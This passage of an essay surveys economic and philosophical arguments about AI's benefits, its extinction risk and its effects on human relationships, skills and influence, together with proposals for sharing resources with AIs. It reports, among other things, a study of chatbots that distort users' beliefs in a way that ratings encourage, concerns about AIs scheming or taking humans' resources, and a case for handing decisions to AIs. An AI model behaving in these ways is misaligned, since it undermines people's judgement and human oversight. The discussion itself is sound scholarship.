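With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. The limit is half the roughly 14% in the one-step example because Jones allows for the ordinary growth that would happen without AI. Doubling life expectancy to 200 raises the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", whereas the benefit of wealth has an upper limit.

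Giving more weight to the future sharpens this contrast. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives but rises to 91% if it does. The 91% figure depends on adding up the welfare of an enormous future population with almost no discounting, so it is a poor guide to what anyone alive would accept.

Jones finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption, and most of the economists he discusses use a γ above 1. But as Sterner and Persson point out, if one person is a hundred times richer than another and γ = 2, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to the poorer one. Anyone who rejects AI's risks because of a high γ should probably also favour far more redistribution than any country now has. Jones also expects poor people to be more willing to gamble than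 rich people, since extra consumption would benefit them more.

His models leave human attachments unchanged, but the one-step example can include a loss of them. Suppose the AI future costs people relationships and roles that make up a sixth of the current value of their lives, or 1 unit out of 6. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk after a thousandfold gain is still about 50%. With γ = 2, the value of life falls slightly below 6, so people should refuse the AI future even if it carries no risk. As with a low ρ, a moderate human loss is decisive because there is a limit to how much wealth can add to the value of life.

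### Bostrom on timing and the cost of delay

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom measures the benefits mostly in years of life, so the limit on how much wealth can improve a life hardly affects his argument. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

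His 97% limit on acceptable risk, which comes from comparing launching now with never launching, depends on a successful launch adding well over a thousand years to the average life. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The best wait in years is

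t = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if this comes out negative. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. People should stop waiting once another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would cost.

Bostrom's formula also implies that the risk at launch in that example is still about 19%. If research halved the risk every year instead, the best wait would be 3.9 years and the remaining risk about 3%. So under this model, it can be optimal both to delay only fairly briefly and to launch with a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone.

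The recommended wait is sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the optimal choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, it is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the optimal choice is once more to launch immediately.

To make the model more realistic, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers can test the finished system. In many versions of the model, the best strategy is then to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full use. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming permanent, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

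The best launch date differs between people. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst off therefore usually favours speed. People's stated opinions may not follow this pattern, partly because they disagree about the risk. Häggström, who gives his age as 58, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

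A critic on LessWrong described the paper as a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's standpoint as the correct one overall, though it might deserve a place in a moral parliament. That standpoint leaves out future generations and counts what happens to each living person separately.

Bostrom considers people who care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is a reasonable answer about timing, but it does not address the risk that a failed launch would kill them all together. Many grandmothers would agree to an operation with a 19% risk of death, but far fewer would agree if a failure also killed their grandchildren.

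Jones recognises this problem in his own work. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree, and that taking their view into account could lower the acceptable risk. People who die in ordinary circumstances usually leave behind people they love and work that others may continue, and extinction would end these too.

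### Attachment to particular people

All these calculations measure amounts, so a low ρ protects the amount of friendship in a life but not any particular friend. If Maria's friends moved away and equally good new friends took their place, H would return to 1 and V would show no loss, whatever the value of ρ. By the same formula, exchanging Ada for Eva would also be acceptable.

An economist could try to repair the formula by giving each loved one a separate entry. If ρ were zero or below, losing any one of them would reduce V to zero, so a widow's life would have no value. If ρ were above zero, enough money or new friends would restore V to its level before her husband died. Many widows have good lives and miss their husbands for decades, and neither version describes them well.

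A more complicated formula could do better, for example by giving each death a large fixed penalty and capping everything else. It might correctly predict which offers the widow would refuse. But it would still describe her loss as a fall in how well her own life was going, when she minds that he is dead. Cohen's defence of existing value is related, because the amount of value a thing contains is not his reason for keeping it.

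A single V for a whole society also can't show that Maria has a reason to look after her sisters that a stranger lacks. Giving each person their own V would solve this, but someone would then have to combine millions of them, and a sister who mattered a great deal to two people might count for very little in the total. If Chang is right about commitment, the weights would also change as people committed to one another, so a government could not measure them once and rely on the result for fifty years.

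Bostrom's count of years also leaves out some attachments that favour moving faster. Many of the 170,000 people who die each day are irreplaceable to someone. A longer average lifespan for people born later would not console a woman whose father is dying of heart failure. For his sake, she might want AI medicine as soon as possible, even at some risk to herself. But if she also has a young son, she might be much less willing to accept a risk to everyone, including him.

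## Whether AI displaces human relationships, skills and influence

The formulas for weighing capability against human goods included an assumed loss of those goods, such as AI halving them. Whether AI causes any such loss is an empirical question that researchers have begun to test partly, mostly with chatbots and mostly over a few weeks.

### Needing one another

In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* (based on a short talk), the philosopher Dan Williams expects AI's most important effects to come from superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well, rather than from machines that threaten our survival. He thinks such tools will gradually make people less dependent on one another.

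People stay attentive to one another partly because they need one another. A man who relies on his neighbour for lifts to the hospital has a reason to ask about her week and to water her plants when she is away. If a self-driving car takes him instead, he gets a better service and may like her as much as before, but they have one less reason to keep in touch. If AI takes over enough small favours, people could drift apart even though each of them is better served and none of them prefers machines to people.

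How much AI would weaken relationships depends largely on how far they rest on practical need. Parents love babies who are no practical use to them, and people visit old friends with dementia who can do nothing in return. Need can also keep bad relationships going, so needing other people less would end some that nobody should miss. A woman who cannot afford to leave an unkind husband might leave if AI made her richer, and her later relationships would be ones she had chosen. The ties most at risk are probably casual ones with colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers, because people often wouldn't talk to them without a practical reason. Some close friendships begin as casual ties of this kind.

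### The economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose that reason to look after people. People would also have less power to steer them, because a strike doesn't threaten employers who don't need the strikers.

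Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge of decisions to lose out to firms that don't, a prediction also made in the lecture *The Silent Consensus*. Skills could suffer even before a job is automated, because once automation looks likely, employers have less reason to train people for the job and young people have less reason to learn it.

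Displacement by AI could end in two ways. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, but most economic activity no longer involves them much. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Beliefs, songs and recipes have always needed living people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that could write, choose and spread ideas among themselves would remove this limit. They could also supply the affection and patience that many people cannot get enough of from others. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools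 and wider audiences than before, though their cultures are marginal in the states where they live.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police might be in much the same position.

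Kulveit and colleagues think many attempts to use one institution to correct another would only move the problem. For example, if wages collapsed and the state paid everyone a generous income, that would deal with poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

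Their evidence consists of arguments about incentives and historical comparisons, which can be interpreted in different ways. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries. It had an established democracy before it found the oil, so institutions built while a government depends on its people may survive once it has other sources of money. But Norway is only a partial test, because the state still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and pay income tax.

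Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the feedback loops in such scenarios all make matters worse and that hardly anyone in them fights back. He thinks real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

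Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. This explains how resistance could fail, but not how often it would. Jedlička expects the struggle over AI to be disruptive in itself, possibly before very advanced systems exist. If he is right, a smooth and unnoticed decline is less likely and serious conflict is more likely.

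### Three claims about loneliness

It is easier to study the effect of AI on relationships than its effect on states, but people often run three different claims together:

- People who use AI more are lonelier.
- Using AI makes people lonelier.
- AI reduces human contact across a society.

A survey can show whether people who use chatbots are lonelier than those who don't, but it can't establish that chatbots are the cause, because people may turn to them when they are already lonely. A randomised trial can show how AI affects the people who take part, but even a perfect trial of individuals would not show how AI affects society as a whole.

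Suppose Nadia used to visit a retired neighbour most weeks for help with her accounts, and now an AI does them. A trial that enrolled Nadia could measure whether she became lonelier, but it would miss the effect on the neighbour, who has lost a regular visitor and may never have used a chatbot. A trial can also overstate how willing people would be to help each other without AI. If a few volunteers give up AI, their friends may happily answer the extra questions, but those friends would have less patience if everyone they knew gave it up at once.

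Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend on the question asked. A podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute reports that 4% of American adults use it for companionship, friendship or romance. Teenagers seem much keener. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which roughly three quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

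Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were small. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less contact, and one standard deviation more contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced contact, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

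The survey also can't show the direction of cause and effect, because Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same follow-up. People may have turned to chatbots because they were seeing less of their friends. More than 60% of the original group did not answer the second survey. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

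Interviews suggest that an average may hide very different experiences. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that an AI partner tends to intensify whatever emotional state someone brings to it, so one person finds relief and another becomes dependent. The sample was small and made up of volunteers from a community that celebrates such relationships, so the study can't show how common either result is.

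Some users become attached to a particular AI, much as people do to one another. Pang and colleagues report that when the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users grieved as if they had lost a human partner, and moderators of their online forum posted suicide hotlines. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists potentially harmful features of these companions, including a company's power to withdraw them and the lack of a natural end to the relationship. It presents these links to harm as hypotheses for others to test.

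### What happens when people take up a chatbot

The best-known evidence in favour of AI companions comes from experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness", published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In a further study, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week of daily use. Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard.

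That is good evidence that a chatbot can make someone less lonely for an evening, but a week is too short to show whether people who get this relief put less effort into seeing their friends. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research finding that companions relieve momentary loneliness and are useful to isolated people, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact. This is especially likely among people who had little support to begin with, who may also be the people companions help most.

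*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, though a trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

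In a larger trial reported in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than open-ended ones did.

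In this trial, participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Journalists have often cited this as proof that chatbots make people lonely. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so although the trial was randomised, this result is a correlation with the same weakness as one from a survey. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial could compare versions of the chatbot with each other but not with having no chatbot.

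### What happens when people give it up

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, made that missing comparison by taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to have a browser extension block more than thirty AI services for either 14 days or one day.

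Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 46th percentile. Participants in this group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt somewhat better supported. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

The result is interesting because participants hardly used AI for company. Most said they used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked AI. The interdependence argument predicts this mechanism, but only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people instead. About 42% reported better social interactions, and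 a similar share reported little or no change.

The study has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so those who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. Participants also had to be willing to stop using AI for a modest payment, and someone who relied on it to cope with a disability might well have refused. In the group that gave up AI for two weeks, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% in the other group. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

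The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 of a standard deviation, larger than during the break. Those who had gone without AI for longer also said they were now using it less. But usage records from participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps the break changed how people used AI rather than how much they used it. Or perhaps taking part changed how they described themselves, which may have affected their reports of loneliness too.

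Still, this is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use causes some loneliness in people who already use it habitually. It doesn't show that taking up AI made them lonelier, because people who stop using it may spend that time with friends even if they used to spend it watching television. Zhao and colleagues want designers to judge an assistant partly by whether it brings people together, but they do not recommend giving up AI.

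### AI that helps people deal with one another

Some AI tools already have that aim. In 2023, Ashish Sharma and colleagues tested one with 300 volunteers who support people on an online mental health platform. As a volunteer typed a reply, the AI suggested ways to make it more empathetic. Replies written with this help scored 19.6% higher for empathy, and the gain was about twice as large among volunteers who found giving support difficult. The person in distress was still talking to a human, who may have become better at listening.

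AI can also help groups that disagree. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, an AI system read people's opinions on divisive political questions and drafted statements the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system displaced the mediators' contribution but improved relations among the participants.

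These findings are about as strong as those on the other side. The experiments were randomised, but they measured the quality of a message or discussion, not whether participants had more friends a year later. AI might also help by giving people more free time. If it did, we would expect people who gave up AI to work longer, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working time. Their participants may have been using the time AI saved to do more work.

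People with severe social anxiety might also benefit. A man who has not spoken to a stranger for months could practise a job interview with a chatbot and then go to a real one. Pang and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI companions provided such temporary support. Whether the support stays temporary probably depends on the product, and a company that earns money from every hour of conversation has little reason to help its customers leave.

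### Skills

The clearest warning that AI may erode skills comes from medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

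A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. If AI caused the fall, the most likely explanation is that doctors had grown used to the machine pointing things out and looked less carefully without it. These doctors were experienced, so trainees who had never worked without AI might do worse.

But the researchers did not randomly decide which centres got AI or when. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. Only 19 doctors took part, and three months was too short to show whether their detection rate would have recovered with practice.

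The finding is also compatible with AI being good for patients overall, since randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while using it. But the doctors may have lost the ability to manage without it. That matters if the system fails or if people later want to stop using it, and being hard to reverse is one reason for caution about an option. A hospital could protect the skill by having doctors do some examinations unaided, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

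This study does not show that people lose what they value in a skill. A doctor may be glad to stop searching for polyps and spend the time talking to patients, but faster work would not console a translator who loved finding the right word. Zhao and colleagues did find that people felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the long break from AI, by 0.18 standard deviations each. But people can feel more competent without being more competent, and neither difference was significant when the break ended.

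### Influence

People's influence depends on forming their own judgements. "Who's in Charge?", a 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers used AI to find those in which a user might end up with distorted beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, a woman might ask whether her boyfriend is manipulating her, accept a confident verdict based only on her account, and send him a message that the chatbot wrote.

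Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle, and they appeared to become more frequent over time. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than other conversations. Companies that train chatbots to get good ratings may therefore encourage the behaviour that weakens people's judgement.

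Even at a rate below one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. However, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not follow users to see what they did next. Friends can also give a confident verdict on somebody's boyfriend after hearing one side, and the study did not measure how often friends do this.

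This differs a lot from what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Someone could reason perfectly well with an AI's help and still have no influence over a government that did not need her, and a country might have a healthy democracy even if many of its citizens let a chatbot choose their words. To track the larger danger, they propose measuring the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from human authors. These figures would show whether people were handing over decisions, but not whether the results were bad for them.

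### What people expect and want

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Half thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% thought it would make them better at it. More people (16%) expected AI to improve creative thinking, but 53% expected it to make people worse at it.

Opinions like these show what people care about, though they are poor evidence of what will happen. About two thirds of the Americans surveyed said AI should play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three quarters said the same about advising people on their faith. Many of the same people were happy for AI to forecast the weather or help develop medicines. They seem to draw much the same distinction as the case for caution, between tasks where only the result matters and pursuits in which people want to deal with one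 another.

People may also say they want one thing and choose another. A man can sincerely hope that everyone will keep asking friends for advice and still ask a chatbot at midnight, because it is available and he doesn't have to worry about being judged. If most people do the same, the habit of asking friends may disappear even though nearly all of them wanted to keep it, much as cars displaced walking in Illich's account of Los Angeles.

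### Far more capable systems

All these studies concern people who still depend on one another for almost everything. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe still needs an employer, a nurse and a plumber. The interdependence argument is about a world in which AI can do the work of all three, so a small effect from today's chatbots does not mean the effect would be small in that world.

The present effect also can't be reliably extrapolated to heavier use, or to systems that could run a company or raise a child. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who had used AI for more hours a day. The length of the habit may matter more than the daily hours, or people who signed up early may differ from everyone else.

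More capable AI could also be much better for human relationships. If it did most paid work and people kept a decent income, parents might have forty more hours a week for their children and friends. An assistant that understood its user very well might notice that he had not seen his brother for months and suggest a visit. It might equally be such good company that he never visited. Present chatbots are too limited to show which would happen more often, and that would depend partly on what companies were paid to build.

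Better evidence would have to come from studying whole communities over several years. Researchers could compare places where AI took over many services early with similar places where this happened late, and ask everyone how they spent their time, including people who never used AI. If friends saw less of each other only in the places that adopted AI early, that would be far more worrying than any result from a study of two weeks without ChatGPT.

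## Whether both can be kept

If AI does displace human goods wherever people adopt it, those who want to keep such goods might live apart from those who want the gains. The gains could also be so large that a tiny part of them would be enough to sustain everything people are attached to, so nobody would have to choose between the two.

### Bernal's divided humanity

The physicist J. D. Bernal considered such a separation in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), before electronic computers existed. He expected some people to replace most of their bodies with machinery, link their minds together and live in space. He admitted that he found the bodily changes distasteful to imagine, and he thought most people would find them more so. But he suggested that humanity might split into "humanizers" and "mechanizers", with each group going its own way instead of fighting until one side won.

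Bernal guessed that scientists, technicians and people who thought like them might make up a tenth of the world's population. If they alone changed, nobody would have to force the change on everyone else. The other nine tenths would keep the Earth, live in peace and plenty, and perhaps happily leave the mechanizers alone. Bernal thought this ought to please both those who wanted knowledge and those who wanted a good life.

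But in his account of that good life, the Earth might become a "human zoo", run so cleverly that its inhabitants would not know anyone was observing or experimenting on them. He also allowed that there might not be room for both groups, in which case the mechanizers would reduce the others' numbers until they were no longer a serious nuisance. Settling space was a convenient way to avoid this. He added that if ordinary people ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late for them to do anything about it.

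Bernal offered this as a possibility and did not campaign for it. He thought scientists' loyalty to other people and their need for helpers and recruits from outside science still held humanity together, but he expected both to weaken with time.

### Why a small share might be enough

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask how humans could live alongside "super-beneficiaries", their name for digital utility monsters. They compare three policies:

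- (A) Humans get all the resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. A coin toss between A and B would give each side, on average, only about half of what it wanted, so both do much better with C. People who are unsure which side is right have a further reason to choose C.

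The figure for humans depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If total resources grew to ten billion times today's level while the number of people stayed the same, each person would consume 10<sup>10</sup> times as much as now under A and 10<sup>6</sup> times as much under C. In the one-step example based on Jones's work, the two policies would then be almost equally good if risk aversion is 2. With logarithmic utility, A would be worth 29.0 and C 19.8, or 68% as much. People who think wealth soon stops improving a life therefore lose least by sharing, and they also have the most reason to refuse to trade their friends for wealth.

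As with Hong's division of resources, a tiny share is enough only when there are many stars to divide. The Sun is one part in ten trillion of Bostrom's supercluster, but 0.01% of the Earth's present resources would support only 800,000 people. Until somebody settles other stars, humans would have to keep far more than 0.01%, which is also when the AIs would have the most to gain by taking the humans' share.

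### A deal over near and distant space

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes dividing resources by distance. The essay argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their values as they learn. One worry is that such AIs might reach conclusions we would find alien. Under the proposed deal, present human values would still govern the region around us, such as the solar system, while the AIs would use distant galaxies to create as much value as possible.

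Each side would get what it cares about most. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to care mainly about what happens on and near Earth, and to care little about remote galaxies unless someone uses them for something ghastly, such as torture chambers. Those galaxies would also take a very long time to reach. They contain nearly all the resources, so anyone who wants the most value overall gives up very little by leaving the solar system alone. The essay gives no evidence of how many people feel this way, but it is plausible that most do.

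The deal could still upset both sides. If the best use of a galaxy turned out to be an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living, many people would be horrified. The AIs would have to tolerate serious moral mistakes in the human region, a drawback Bentham's Bulldog accepts.

It is also unclear what "present values" would mean after ten thousand years. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be frightening to lock in any one generation's values, and compares it to ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. The deal would do this if it held the solar system to the values of 2026. If residents could change their minds, the deal would protect their right to decide, but they might abandon the crafts, customs and even the human form that their ancestors had wanted to protect.

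The essay recommends that, before any handover, people have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and have seen them make good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. It also recommends that an early handover include a legal process for humans to take power back. That process would address part of the case for caution, as long as the AIs obeyed the law.

### Clippy and the neighbours

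Shulman and Bostrom's argument relies heavily on humans needing only a small share of the available resources. But on Bostrom's larger estimate, even 0.01% of the supercluster would have room for 10<sup>34</sup> lives a century. An AI that cared only about total well-being would not consider that a small amount to set aside for us. A more secure arrangement would need AIs that left us alone for some reason other than how little we need.

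In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares utilitarianism to Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. He points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, also use up our bodies, to make pleasure. He calls the alternative "niceness", which includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it. If aliens do not want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, even if someone else could use their planet better.

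He imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and they fill their backyards with stacked boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Over time they grow richer and more powerful than everyone else, entirely by honest means. They will use most of the galaxies for paperclips, while other people keep secure homes that are very ample by today's standards.

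Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from a group killing everyone else and taking their things. We may use force against invaders that we may not use against competitors, and distant galaxies do not belong to us. On this view, humans who kept their homes but lost a fair race for the stars would have much to regret, but they would not have been robbed.

Niceness would also constrain humans. Carlsmith argues that if we share a society with AIs whose interests matter morally, their having different values is not enough reason to deny them influence. Nor could a person justify tormenting digital minds on a home computer as a private matter. He accepts that respect for law and property may not be enough for a good future. People who care about love and beauty could lose everything through legal trades, so they need to keep enough power to protect what they value.

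### Keeping the promise

Both goods could survive together only if three things were true:

- The protected share stays protected for a very long time.
- Human goods survive outside a reserve, or can flourish fully inside one.
- Nobody gains a decisive advantage by giving those goods up.

An agreement that looks safe over a human lifetime can still be too unreliable to protect a species over the long term. If it has a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, it is more likely than not to fail within about 700 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would need to be about one in ten million.

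Shulman and Bostrom show how the agreement could fail even if everyone followed fair and familiar rules. Suppose a government gives every person and every digital mind the same basic income. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly and live cheaply, so the payment might fall below what a human needs to survive. If each copy could vote, digital minds would soon control taxes and property law.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that we might adopt for ourselves in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they made. Someone who duplicated himself might have to share his one vote with the duplicates. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same.

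That might work, but it means choosing people's preferences so that they agree to give us special treatment. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this problem and compare it to engineering the character of human children. They still think a protected human share could be defensible as a practical compromise, since societies already spend a great deal on protecting the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Such protection can fail, however, and poachers have killed many white rhinos despite it.

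### How willing guardians could fail

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives reasons to worry even if the digital minds keep their promise and sincerely want to protect us. He writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it.

In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near. The ants have no concept of disease, so the humans never study it, and the colonies collapse when an infection spreads. In another, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. They are truly sad when an anteater eats some ants before the humans can kill it.

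The ants could try to prevent such schemes by allowing only actions that an ant would recognise. The humans could then lead an infected ant away from its nest but not use an antifungal drug, and again many colonies would die. Although nobody in these stories wishes the ants any harm, strict instructions stop the humans from helping, and loose ones let them do things the ants would hate if they could understand them.

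In the memoir closest to the deal over near and distant space, humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and spread across the galaxy to guard it, watching for new diseases and planning to move the Earth as the Sun changes. The ants are safe but can never leave, because life elsewhere would require slightly different hills. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to go. In a last attempt to do better, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and has engineers accelerate some of them to nearly the speed of light.

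Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligent AI, but anyone drafting a treaty with one would have the same trouble. We would ask for protection from the dangers we know about. The comparison with ants may be too gloomy, since we, unlike ants, can read a treaty and complain about it. Conitzer discusses the possibility that AI will stay close enough to us that we can still contribute usefully to decisions, though he sees little reason to be confident of it. If we could still follow what was happening, we could ask for new terms. But we would have little to bargain with, so getting them would depend on how much the AIs cared about our wishes.

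### Living in a reserve

Some goods would do very well in a protected region. A father there could bring up his daughter, sing in a choir and grow old with his wife, no matter who owned distant galaxies. Other goods depend on a person's place in the wider world.

In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith separates work from the values that direct it and from the things it protects. If you hire a guard to watch over your sleeping children, the guard does the work, but your values direct it and your children benefit. AI could take over the guard's job while your values still direct the work and your children still benefit. Carlsmith is confident that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost anything, and thinks only massive limits on competition could keep them important to the economy.

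This is fine for someone who only wants the children to be safe, but not for a guard who values being the person they rely on. More resources would not help him, because an AI that protects the children better removes the need for him. He could go on patrolling as a hobby, and might enjoy it, but he would know that the children would be just as safe if he stayed at home.

Influence raises a similar problem. People in a protected solar system could still hold elections and run their own towns, but they would have no say over nearly everything else in the universe. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already let elected representatives decide for us and do not let children vote, and that taking part in decisions may be valuable only because it improves them. But voters can dismiss their representatives and children can vote once they grow up, while people in the protected solar system might never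 gain a say in what happens outside it.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that AI control could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost influence. That is a strong reason for humans to accept the loss if the AIs would treat those minds better. But someone who hopes that humanity will shape the distant future would still be giving up that hope.

### Values that sacrifice everything to growth

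Even a well-protected reserve needs protectors who can compete with rivals. Many people who think about the far future expect good values to compete on equal terms. They rely on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good aims can copy whatever works for anyone else. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they made with them. The two could also agree not to waste resources on racing each other, since both would rather use those resources for their own goals.

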